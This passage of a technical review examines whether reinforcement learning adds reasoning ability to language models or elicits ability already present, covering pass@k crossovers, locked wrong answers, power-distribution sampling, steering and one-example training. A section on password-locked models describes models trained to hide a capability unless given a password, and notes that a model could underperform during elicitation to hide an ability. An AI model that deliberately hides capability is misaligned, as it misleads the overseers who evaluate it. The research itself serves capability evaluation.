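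Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand to check for lucky guesses. Among school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts, the base model had solved 25, and 24 of these had at least one solution with valid reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that looked easy to guess. Of the hardest problems left, the base model solved seven, with valid reasoning on five, flawed reasoning on one and a solution too abbreviated to judge on one. The trained model solved six, four of them with valid reasoning. These checks show that the base model's rare successes often come from valid reasoning, but the AIME sample is far too small to estimate how much guessing raises the curve.

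Wen and colleagues instead changed the measure to CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. The formula is the same, except that $c$ is now the number of attempts that meet both conditions. In the earlier example, if only one of the two correct answers has correct reasoning, CoT-pass@5 is 0.5, compared with 0.78 for pass@5.

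They applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO recipe. On ordinary pass@k the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When solutions also had to show sound reasoning, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was largest on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. On Minerva the trained model showed no improvement.

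Reading that many solutions by hand was impractical, so a language model with 8 billion parameters judged them. It checked each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues report results for accepting a solution when at least one check passed, when most did, and when all did. The AIME gap appeared under all three rules. Repeated checks help with random errors, but less with a judge that makes the same mistake each time. Small error rates also matter more when there are many attempts. If a base model reaches the right answer to a problem ten times in 1,024 attempts, always by bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad solutions, the problem has a 40 percent chance of counting as solved.

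The judge can also be too strict with the base model. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so a base model that skips steps may lose credit on a problem it can solve. The trained model writes out its reasoning more fully, which helps the reader but is different from solving new problems. Wen and colleagues checked some judgements by hand and found the judge fairly reliable, but their main comparison covered only one pair of models.

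They also explain why rewarding answers alone should improve reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. The answer check acts as a noisy verifier of the reasoning, with $J = \alpha - \beta$, so training makes sound reasoning more common as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. The argument applies to the training problems, and it would also hold if the base model had already produced all the sound solutions that training made more common.

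### Which crossovers are real

Most published crossovers are two lines that cross on a plot, and chance can make lines cross. Error bars at each $k$ don't settle the matter, because the estimates for neighbouring values of $k$ come from the same rollouts and err together. Yang's study treats the whole curve as one object. For each problem it subtracts the base model's estimated pass@k from the trained model's, and averages over problems:

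$$D(k) = \text{pass@}k^{\text{trained}} - \text{pass@}k^{\text{base}}$$

To see how far this curve could move by chance, Yang gives each problem a random weight, keeps that weight the same at every $k$, and repeats this 4,000 times. This gives a band that should contain the entire true curve 95 percent of the time. Yang counts a crossover as supported if the band is wholly above zero at some $k$ and wholly below zero at a larger $k$.

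Yang tested nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one met this standard, and only narrowly. It no longer did after a correction for the number of models tested. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. For all four, the curves crossed visibly, at between 25 and 74 attempts, but three of those crossovers could have been due to chance.

The token limit could decide the result by itself, because base models usually run out of tokens more often. This is what happened with DeepScaleR-1.5B on one set of 1,000 problems:

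| Token limit | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | No crossover |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported |

On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models reached the limit more often than the base model and scored lower at every number of attempts tested.

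For a cleaner test, Yang collected the 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and gave each model 128 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens. In the table, a lost problem is one that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did, and a won problem is the reverse. The trained model's lead at 128 attempts equals the problems won minus the problems lost, divided by 1,060, and the counts of problems won were derived from this formula.

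| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | Supported crossover | Lost | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, first behind at 11 to 61 attempts | 33 | 12 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, first behind at 12 to 63 attempts | 33 | 11 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No | 14 | 22 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No | 22 | 21 |

So crossovers happen, but they are small, and not every trained model has one. They may be less likely in larger models, but the four models were also trained differently. AceReason's lead was also still shrinking at 128 attempts.

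Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO in four slightly different ways and tested the resulting models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at 4,096. Only one of the four crossovers met the full standard. A loss of this size is hard to detect even with 3,000 problems.

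### Problems locked into a wrong answer

Training can help on one problem and hurt on another that was equally hard for the base model, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. The base model behind ProRL solved two AIME 2024 problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. If its chance of solving the second problem had stayed the same, the probability of 128 straight failures would be less than one in a million.

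Most hard problems became easier. Yang traces the crossovers to the 33 lost problems, about 3 percent of the set, and reports that removing them makes the crossovers disappear. At 128 attempts this is bound to happen, because the trained model wins or ties on every remaining problem. Some of the 33 losses are probably bad luck. If the base model has a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and training doesn't change that, the trained model will still fail all 128 attempts about 37 percent of the time. In an earlier run with ProRL, Yang drew 4,352 attempts on each of 22 lost problems. The model solved nine of them but still never solved the other 13.

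The model's responses to the lost problems are better evidence. More than 99 percent of them reached a final answer, so the model was not running out of tokens. On the 1,060-problem set, a single wrong answer made up 51 to 58 percent of the responses to a lost problem, compared with 32 percent on similarly hard problems that the model could still solve. In half the cases, that answer was also the base model's most common mistake. Yang calls such problems "locked."

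Yang then gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution by the base model and had ProRL continue it. None of 288 continuations succeeded from the first 128 tokens, and 17 percent succeeded from the first 4,096, which were often nearly the whole solution. On one olympiad problem, the trained model's reasoning identified the overlap between regions that the right answer depends on, then questioned that step and returned to the wrong answer, 89/125, which the model gave in 125 of 128 attempts.

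A simple model shows how two equally hard problems can go opposite ways. Yang starts from the formula for reward with a drift penalty and adds a general sharpening, which raises each response's base probability to a power $1/\tau$ above 1. The new log-odds of success on problem $i$ are

$$\text{logit}\,q_i = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\text{logit}\,p_i + h_i + \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the success rates before and after training, $1/\lambda$ is the effect of the reward, and $h_i$ depends on how the model spreads its probability across responses. $h_i$ is low when most of the wrong responses make the same mistake.

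Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and each problem has only one correct response that the model ever gives. On the first problem, the model gives the same wrong response the remaining 90 percent of the time. On the second, it gives 90 different wrong responses, each 1 percent of the time. Sharpening squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1, and the reward multiplies the odds of success by 5. The success rate on the first problem falls from 10 to 6 percent, because squaring favours the most likely response, which is wrong. The success rate on the second rises to 85 percent, because the most likely response is correct.

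### Why training loses solvable problems

In the simplest version of that formula, without sharpening, every problem the model can solve at all becomes easier. The losses must therefore come from something this version leaves out, and two papers from 2026 offer explanations.

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the shrinkage to a shortage of correct responses during training. If the base model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct response and so produce no update. At a success rate of 10 percent, the figure is 43 percent. Zhou calls problems in this range "boundary" problems. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the shared parameters and make the model's responses less varied, so the model may stop producing the rare correct solution before training has reinforced it.

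To test this, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH using either ordinary GRPO or a variant. The variant first draws eight responses to each problem from the base model. If none is correct, it keeps the trained model close to the base model on that problem instead of rewarding it. Over three seeds, ordinary GRPO averaged 25.1 percent with one attempt and 68.3 percent with 256, while the variant averaged 29.0 and 73.0 percent. The base model scored 69.1 percent with 256 attempts.

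The results need confirming before anyone relies on them. The drop from 69.1 to 68.3 is about the size of the variation between seeds. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems under GRPO but 201 lost problems in total, and does not explain the discrepancy. The scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match Yue and colleagues' published figures to the decimal at 1 and 256 attempts, although Zhou describes a much longer run with larger batches. Zhou's results are therefore not an independent replication.

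The arithmetic about missing successes is sound but can't fully explain the result. The base model solved the AIME problem that the ProRL model stopped solving in 11 percent of attempts, so about six in ten groups of eight responses would contain a correct one. Another problem with the same base success rate became easy after training.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, starts from the idea that a model chooses among strategies that it uses on many problems. Let $w_j$ be the probability of choosing strategy $j$, and $q_{xj}$ the chance that it solves problem $x$. The model's success rate on that problem is

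$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

Training changes only the $w_j$, which must add up to 1, so making one strategy more common makes at least one other less common. Liu proves that if each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, every update that raises the average single-attempt score lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

For example, suppose strategy A solves eight of ten problems and strategy B solves only the other two. The base model picks A 60 percent of the time and B otherwise, so it scores 56 percent on a single attempt. After training, it picks A 90 percent of the time and scores 74 percent, but its success rate on B's problems falls from 40 to 10 percent. With three or more attempts per problem, the base model has the higher expected score. This also explains how training can raise the success rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally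 hard, if the two depend on different strategies.

Liu gives a counterexample showing that the theorem's conclusion can fail when its conditions are not met. Each of three strategies is the best on one of three problems, but the third strategy is nearly as good as the best one on the other two problems. A model that splits its attempts 60 to 40 between the first two strategies solves the problems 96, 94 and 50 percent of the time. If it switches entirely to the third, it solves them 96, 96 and 100 percent of the time, so it does no worse on any problem. Even when performance must fall on some problem, a crossover is guaranteed only if the decline affects the problems that were hardest for the base model.

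A bigger limitation is that the $q_{xj}$ never change in this model, so training can make a strategy more common but can't make it work better. If practice made a language model's algebra more reliable, every problem that uses algebra could improve at once. Wang and colleagues give an example of this kind of gain, a five-step solution in which each step becomes more reliable. The conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore follows largely from assuming that training can't make a strategy work better.

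Liu's evidence doesn't test that assumption. Thousands of simulated cases agree with the theorem, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how language models behave. Liu examines only one published result, Zhou's table, where the crossover on Omni-MATH is the same 0.8-point difference. All four models in Yang's table lost some problems, as the theorem would predict, but chance alone would also produce some losses.

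### What a crossover implies about acquisition

A crossover shows that training made some solvable problems much harder for the model. The model may still have learned something new, because pass@k measures only the net effect of gains and losses. At 128 attempts, ProRL fell behind its base model because it failed on 33 problems that the base had solved, but it also solved 11 that the base had not. Those 11 might reflect new abilities, which can't be seen in the overall curve.

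The absence of a crossover is equally weak evidence that the model acquired new capability. Suppose the base model has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem per attempt, and training raises that to 5 percent. At 16 attempts the scores are 15 and 56 percent, and at 128 they are 72 and 99.9 percent. The trained model leads at any number of attempts a team is likely to try, although the base model could already solve every problem and catches up only at around 1,000 attempts. This weakens *KARL*'s argument that improvement at every number of attempts indicates new capability.

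Evidence that training added a new capability has to come from individual problems that the trained model solves regularly and with sound reasoning, and that the base model fails across a large, stated number of attempts. How much a crossover matters in practice depends on the user. The trained model is better for someone who takes the first answer, but the base model may be better for someone who can check answers automatically and run hundreds of attempts.

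### How to run the comparison

The problems should be new to both models and have answers that are hard to guess, such as long or symbolic answers rather than small whole numbers. Programs are also harder to guess, but if the tests are weak, more attempts make it more likely that a wrong program will pass. The token limit should be high enough that few responses from either model are cut off, and the team should report how many were. If raising the limit changes the result, the lower limit was part of the cause of the original result.

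The number of attempts per problem should at least equal the largest $k$ that the team wants to discuss. The team can't safely extend a curve past the data, because 256 attempts can barely distinguish a success rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. At either rate, 256 attempts usually produce no successes, but 4,096 attempts produce at least one success 98 percent of the time at the higher rate and 4 percent of the time at the lower. Once there are enough attempts to cover the largest $k$, adding problems is a better use of computing time than adding attempts. In Yang's simulations of a real but small loss, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each detected the loss 88 percent of the time, while 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each used the same amount of computing and detected it 49 percent of the time.

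The team then calculates the difference between the models on each problem, with a confidence band that covers the whole curve, and publishes how many problems the trained model won and lost. Some problems in each group will be there by luck, because the team picked them for their extreme results. Drawing new attempts from both models on all of these problems removes much of that luck. If the base model solves a "won" problem in the second round, it could solve it all along. For the problems that remain, someone should read the trained model's correct solutions and the base model's wrong ones, since a base model that gets only the last line wrong is missing much less than one that never finds the method.

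## Trying to reach the same score without reinforcement learning

Sampling the base model many times shows which problems it can solve at all. It doesn't show whether the model could have become reliable at them without reinforcement learning. Researchers test this by looking for another way to reach the trained model's score. If a method that could hardly have taught the model anything produces the same gain, the model probably had the ability already. The results are easiest to compare as the share of the gain that the method recovers:

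$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{RL}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $S$ is accuracy on one test. The less a method could teach the model, the more strongly a gain recovered that way suggests that the skill was already there. A short instruction or new sampling settings give the model almost no information about how to solve the problems, and a worked example contains a few hundred words of mathematics. Steering adds chosen patterns to the model's internal activity while it writes, so it can supply any information those patterns contain. Training on a single problem can change every parameter, though all the feedback concerns one answer. Training on thousands of solutions could teach a great deal, so a gain recovered that way is only weak evidence of existing skill.

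### Worked examples in the prompt

An instruction alone can recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning, as the forced Python opening did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, put one solved problem in front of each test question. This raised the same model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0 to 75.4 percent, which is 87 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning on that one problem (79.2 percent). Four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code raised the score to only 59.2 percent, or 29 percent of the gain, so the result depended largely on the choice of example.

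How close a model can come to its reinforcement learning score without that training also depends on the test. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model a few worked examples. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, almost the 76.0 percent reached with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, its score rose from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, compared with 61.4 percent with reinforcement learning.

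A low share on a harder test may be due to the worked examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that longer worked examples generally raise scores on MATH-500. But examples can limit how long a model reasons on harder problems, so the new model's developers leave them out for those problems.

### Drawing whole responses from a sharpened distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no examples, training or verifier. They change only how they draw responses from the base model. If $p(y)$ is the model's probability of writing the whole response $y$, they aim to draw from the power distribution

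$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

with $\alpha = 4$. A response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Yang's formula for locked problems contains the same sharpening, combined with a reward.

Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with step A, which has one continuation, or step B, which has three. The response that starts with A has a probability of 0.4, and each of the three that start with B has 0.2. Ordinary sampling starts with A 40 percent of the time. With $\alpha = 2$, a low temperature squares the probabilities of the first step, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it starts with A only 31 percent of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of whole responses, which gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so it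 starts with A 57 percent of the time. Unlike low temperature, which favours steps with many possible continuations, the power distribution favours steps that lead to a very likely complete solution.

Nobody can compute the sum in the formula, because it runs over every possible response. Karan and Du get around this with a standard technique called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a draft $y$, and the algorithm picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it, which gives a new version $y'$. The algorithm keeps the new version with probability

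$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y\,|\,y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y'\,|\,y)}\right)$$

where $q(y'|y)$ is the chance that a rewrite turns $y$ into $y'$. The sum appears in both versions' probabilities and cancels. Karan and Du build up each response in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites per block. On MATH-500 this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The method was compared with GRPO models trained on problems from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Those models did not train on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

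| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
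| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, sampling from the power distribution recovers 87 percent of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning, but lowering the temperature alone recovers 67 percent. An evaluator who had tuned the base model's sampling settings fairly would not have counted that 67 percent as a gain. Reinforcement learning added 9.5 points over the low-temperature score, and the power distribution recovers 5.8 of them.

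The Phi results are a weaker comparison because GRPO hardly improved that model on MATH-500 and made it worse at programming. A method that beats this GRPO run wouldn't necessarily beat a more successful one.

Karan and Du's method also did better than GRPO on MATH-500 with several attempts per problem, and it matched the base model with many attempts. It raised single-attempt accuracy without the loss of variety that often comes with reinforcement learning.

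This is good evidence that most of the Qwen gain on MATH-500 was available in the base model. It does not distinguish reasoning from memorisation, because a memorised solution is also a very likely response, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had almost certainly been trained on much of that test.

### Letting the trained model choose the next kind of step

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. They first sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, based on the model's internal activity as it wrote them. For each category they found a steering vector, a fixed pattern that can be added to the base model's internal activity to make that kind of step more likely.

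Then they ran both models on the same text. The hybrid wrote the next token directly when the two models agreed on it. When they disagreed, the trained model's activity determined the category, and the base model wrote the token with that category's vector added. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, this happened for about 5 to 12 percent of tokens.

The table shows what share of the gap between the base and trained models the hybrid recovered. The last column shows this for a separate set of 1,000 MATH problems.

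| Base model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating solutions by DeepSeek's R1 | 32% | 15% | 13% |

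The average for reinforcement learning is 76 percent, but the small models and the easy test raise it. For the two larger models, about half the gap on the MATH problems remains unexplained.

The choice of category mattered. On two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77 percent of the gap, while adding the vector of a random category recovered 20 to 28 percent. Replacing the vectors with random patterns made the base model worse.

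Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has. The hybrid supports this, but it needs the trained model at every token to determine whether and how to steer the base model, and researchers could build it only after the reinforcement learning was finished. Choosing the next step is also a large part of solving a problem, so whether the model gained an ability here depends on how "ability" is defined.

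### What changes inside the model

Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to track the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct during a 600-step training run. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break. The researchers built one dictionary from the model's activity at 13 points in the run, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

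Most of the change was in about ten features. The ones that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, mathematical markup and breaks between steps. When Du and colleagues steered the untrained model by adding these features, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0 to 19.2 percent, slightly above the trained model's 17.5. Ignoring format, the untrained, steered and trained models scored 27.5, 33.3 and 30.8 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the short training run had mostly taught the model to put its answers in the format the verifier required.

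Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy regardless of format was 40.8 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the untrained model in the same test. Because this measure ignores format, better formatting can't explain the gain of about 11 points.

They also checked whether the base model could already solve problems that it seemed to learn through training. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got them right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5 percent of samples were correct, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation. But because they tested only 29 problems, there could still be up to about a tenth of all such problems that the base model can't solve.

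Eliciting the ability by steering was much harder. When Du and colleagues removed a set of features that arithmetic depends on from a trained model, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. Removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These features stayed active as the trained model wrote but faded in the base model. The small gain from steering is weak evidence that the base model lacked the skill, because the sampling test suggests that it could often do the arithmetic.

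In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model a better internal representation of mistakes. They planted errors in correct GSM8K solutions, for instance by adding 3 to a number, and trained a simple classifier to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. Across 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, the classifier's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A similar classifier, trained to tell early checkpoints from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance on the reasoning steps.

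So training seems to have changed how this model gives its answer more than how it represents errors before answering. But this study first measured the model 200 steps into reinforcement learning. In Du and colleagues' run, about 86 percent of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. If OLMo's representation of errors improved equally early, this study would have missed it. Single-attempt accuracy also rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 percent over the checkpoints, so there is little gain to explain.

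### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Wang and colleagues kept reinforcement learning but removed nearly all the training data. One of their training problems is to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, could already do everything except reliably take the cube root of 2,048 at the end. The answer key listed 12.8, although the correct value is about 12.7.

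Each training batch contained only copies of a single problem, and the model sampled 1,024 responses per step. The best single problem, a geometry problem, raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score. The average over six mathematics tests rose from 17.6 percent to 35.7 percent with the single problem and 35.9 percent with the larger set. These scores come from the checkpoints that did best on the tests, which inflates the results of both runs.

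One problem can't cover all the algebra, number theory and probability that the model got better at. Much of the gain was also unrelated to mathematics. When training on the sail problem rewarded any readable final answer, right or wrong, the model reached 65.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 72.8 percent when training rewarded the listed answer. The readable-answer reward produced 80 percent of the gain on that test and 67 percent of the average gain across all six tests.

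Working on that problem helped the model with others, which accounts for the remaining 7.4 points. When Wang and colleagues reduced the problem to the cube root alone, the model reached only 65.4 percent, no better than with the readable-answer reward. They suggest that a problem with several steps gives the model more ways of reasoning to explore. On the sail problem, the model's training accuracy was close to 100 percent before step 100, yet its test scores kept rising slowly for more than a thousand steps. This is partly because an extra term in the training objective rewards varied output, which led to occasional mistakes, so the model continued to receive a learning signal.

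Although the model trained on only one example, it produced about two million responses over two thousand steps, each with its own reward. That much practice could make a model better at checking or organising its work. The result makes it unlikely that the model learned new mathematical facts, but doesn't rule out an improvement in a general skill.

The effect is also much smaller outside the Qwen family. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score rose from 17.5 percent to 19.0 percent with one problem and to 19.8 percent with the full set. A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem designed to combine several subjects worked even better.

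### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

In all these experiments, nobody knows for certain what the base model could do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by making models whose abilities they knew. They fine-tuned a capable model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to bring the ability back without using the password.

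Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks where the model writes out a full response, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations from one group of problems also recovered hidden performance on others, and sometimes unlocked abilities hidden behind a different password. Training on Wang and colleagues' single problem had a similarly broad effect, which fits the idea that it released abilities the model already had.

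Reinforcement learning also recovered most of the hidden performance when Greenblatt and colleagues had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, provided the demonstrations were not too poor. In programming, the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning restored most of the skill of the original 7-billion-parameter model. Someone who saw only the scores before and after reinforcement learning could easily have mistaken the restored skill for a new ability.

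These experiments show that a model can quickly display an ability it is known to have, but not that quick improvement happens only when the ability was already there. A team can test this by giving the same few demonstrations to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves as much, it is learning the skill from the demonstrations.

The lock may also be easier to undo than whatever keeps an ordinary base model from using what it knows, because the researchers added it by fine-tuning and could remove it the same way. However, they found broadly similar results when they trained small models with the lock from the start.

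### When the attempt fails, or teaches too much

Fine-tuning did not fully restore one of the locked abilities, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code. After fine-tuning on reference explanations, the model still performed well below its level with the password. Fine-tuning on explanations from the capable model itself brought it close to that level. The model had the ability all along but couldn't imitate the form of the reference explanations well. Failure to reproduce a gain is therefore only weak evidence that the model acquired a new ability, though the evidence gets stronger as more varied methods fail. A model may also underperform during the elicitation training itself, which would hide an ability from this kind of test.

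The opposite mistake is to use a method that adds the skill. In distillation, a model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, and these can contain methods that the model would never have produced. Venhoff and colleagues compared two further-trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B on MATH-500. The one trained with reinforcement learning scored 95.8 percent, and the one trained by distillation scored 97.5 percent. Steering the base model recovered 60 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 15 percent of the gain from distillation, though Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their steering vectors may have suited the distilled models badly. Yue and colleagues' distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts, which also suggests that distillation can add ability. A team that matches a reinforcement learning gain by distilling thousands of solutions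 has therefore not shown that the base model already had the ability.

Matching a total score is not enough either, because two methods can reach the same score by solving different problems. Suppose the base model solves 50 of 100 problems, and reinforcement learning and a new sampling method each add 25. If only 10 of the added problems are the same, the sampling method matches the whole gain in score but solves only 40 percent of the problems that reinforcement learning added. The 15 problems solved only with reinforcement learning are the ones to examine for a new ability.

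## Training on tasks the base model cannot do

Most attempts to tell whether reinforcement learning adds an ability or draws out an existing one are limited because outsiders don't know what the base model learned in pretraining. Some researchers avoid this problem by pretraining a small model themselves or by inventing tasks that no model can have seen. Their experiments provide the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability.

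### Pretraining a model on known data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. A program creates a network of quantities, each calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and turns it into a story about a zoo, a school or a film festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty.

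Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and the model could solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. An attempt counted as correct only if the final answer and every intermediate step were right, so guessing the final answer was not enough.

The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training on any of the four ranges raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were not in the model's training data. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. When the training problems had 17 to 20 operations, the reward stalled because the model hardly ever earned any.

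Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability only when pretraining has left room for it and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion of ability on ordinary mathematics, which pretraining covers heavily.

However, the longer problems still use the same four operations, so pass@128 can rise sharply because the model does familiar steps more reliably, as in Wang and colleagues' five-step example. If a model's accuracy on each of 18 operations rises from 65 to 85 percent, its chance of solving the whole problem at least once in 128 attempts rises from 5 percent to over 99 percent. The experiment does rule out that the model was recalling long solutions from pretraining.

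The models also had to learn the basics of a setting during pretraining. In another experiment, pretraining covered problems of all lengths in one setting, such as the zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. The models did not learn to solve longer problems in the second setting when it made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, but at 1 percent they learned to solve even those with 20 operations.

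Mid-training can produce some of the same gains as reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the two using equal amounts of compute. They counted each rollout token as 5/3 of an ordinary training token, because reinforcement learning involves generating the rollout, comparing it with a reference model and training on it. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of it for reinforcement learning worked better.

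### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct skills it could not already have had. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, with names such as func_16, which removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". The model first worked out examples with each function's definition in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, so that it had to remember what each function did.

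In the second stage, the model saw only the names. The researchers trained it on one group of functions and tested it on combinations of the others, so it could not have memorised the combinations in the test. They compared three kinds of training:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
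| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs also reached about 15 percent on chains of four functions, up from 1 percent. The researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning on a mix of single functions and pairs. On problems with five functions, its lead over the first-stage model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, which the first-stage model could often solve given enough attempts, the lead shrank as the number of attempts rose. Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of learning does not show up on benchmarks full of problems the base model can already solve.

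The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95, 14 and 18 to make 99. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17 percent of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with no further Countdown practice, it solved 35 percent. A model with the same string training that had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

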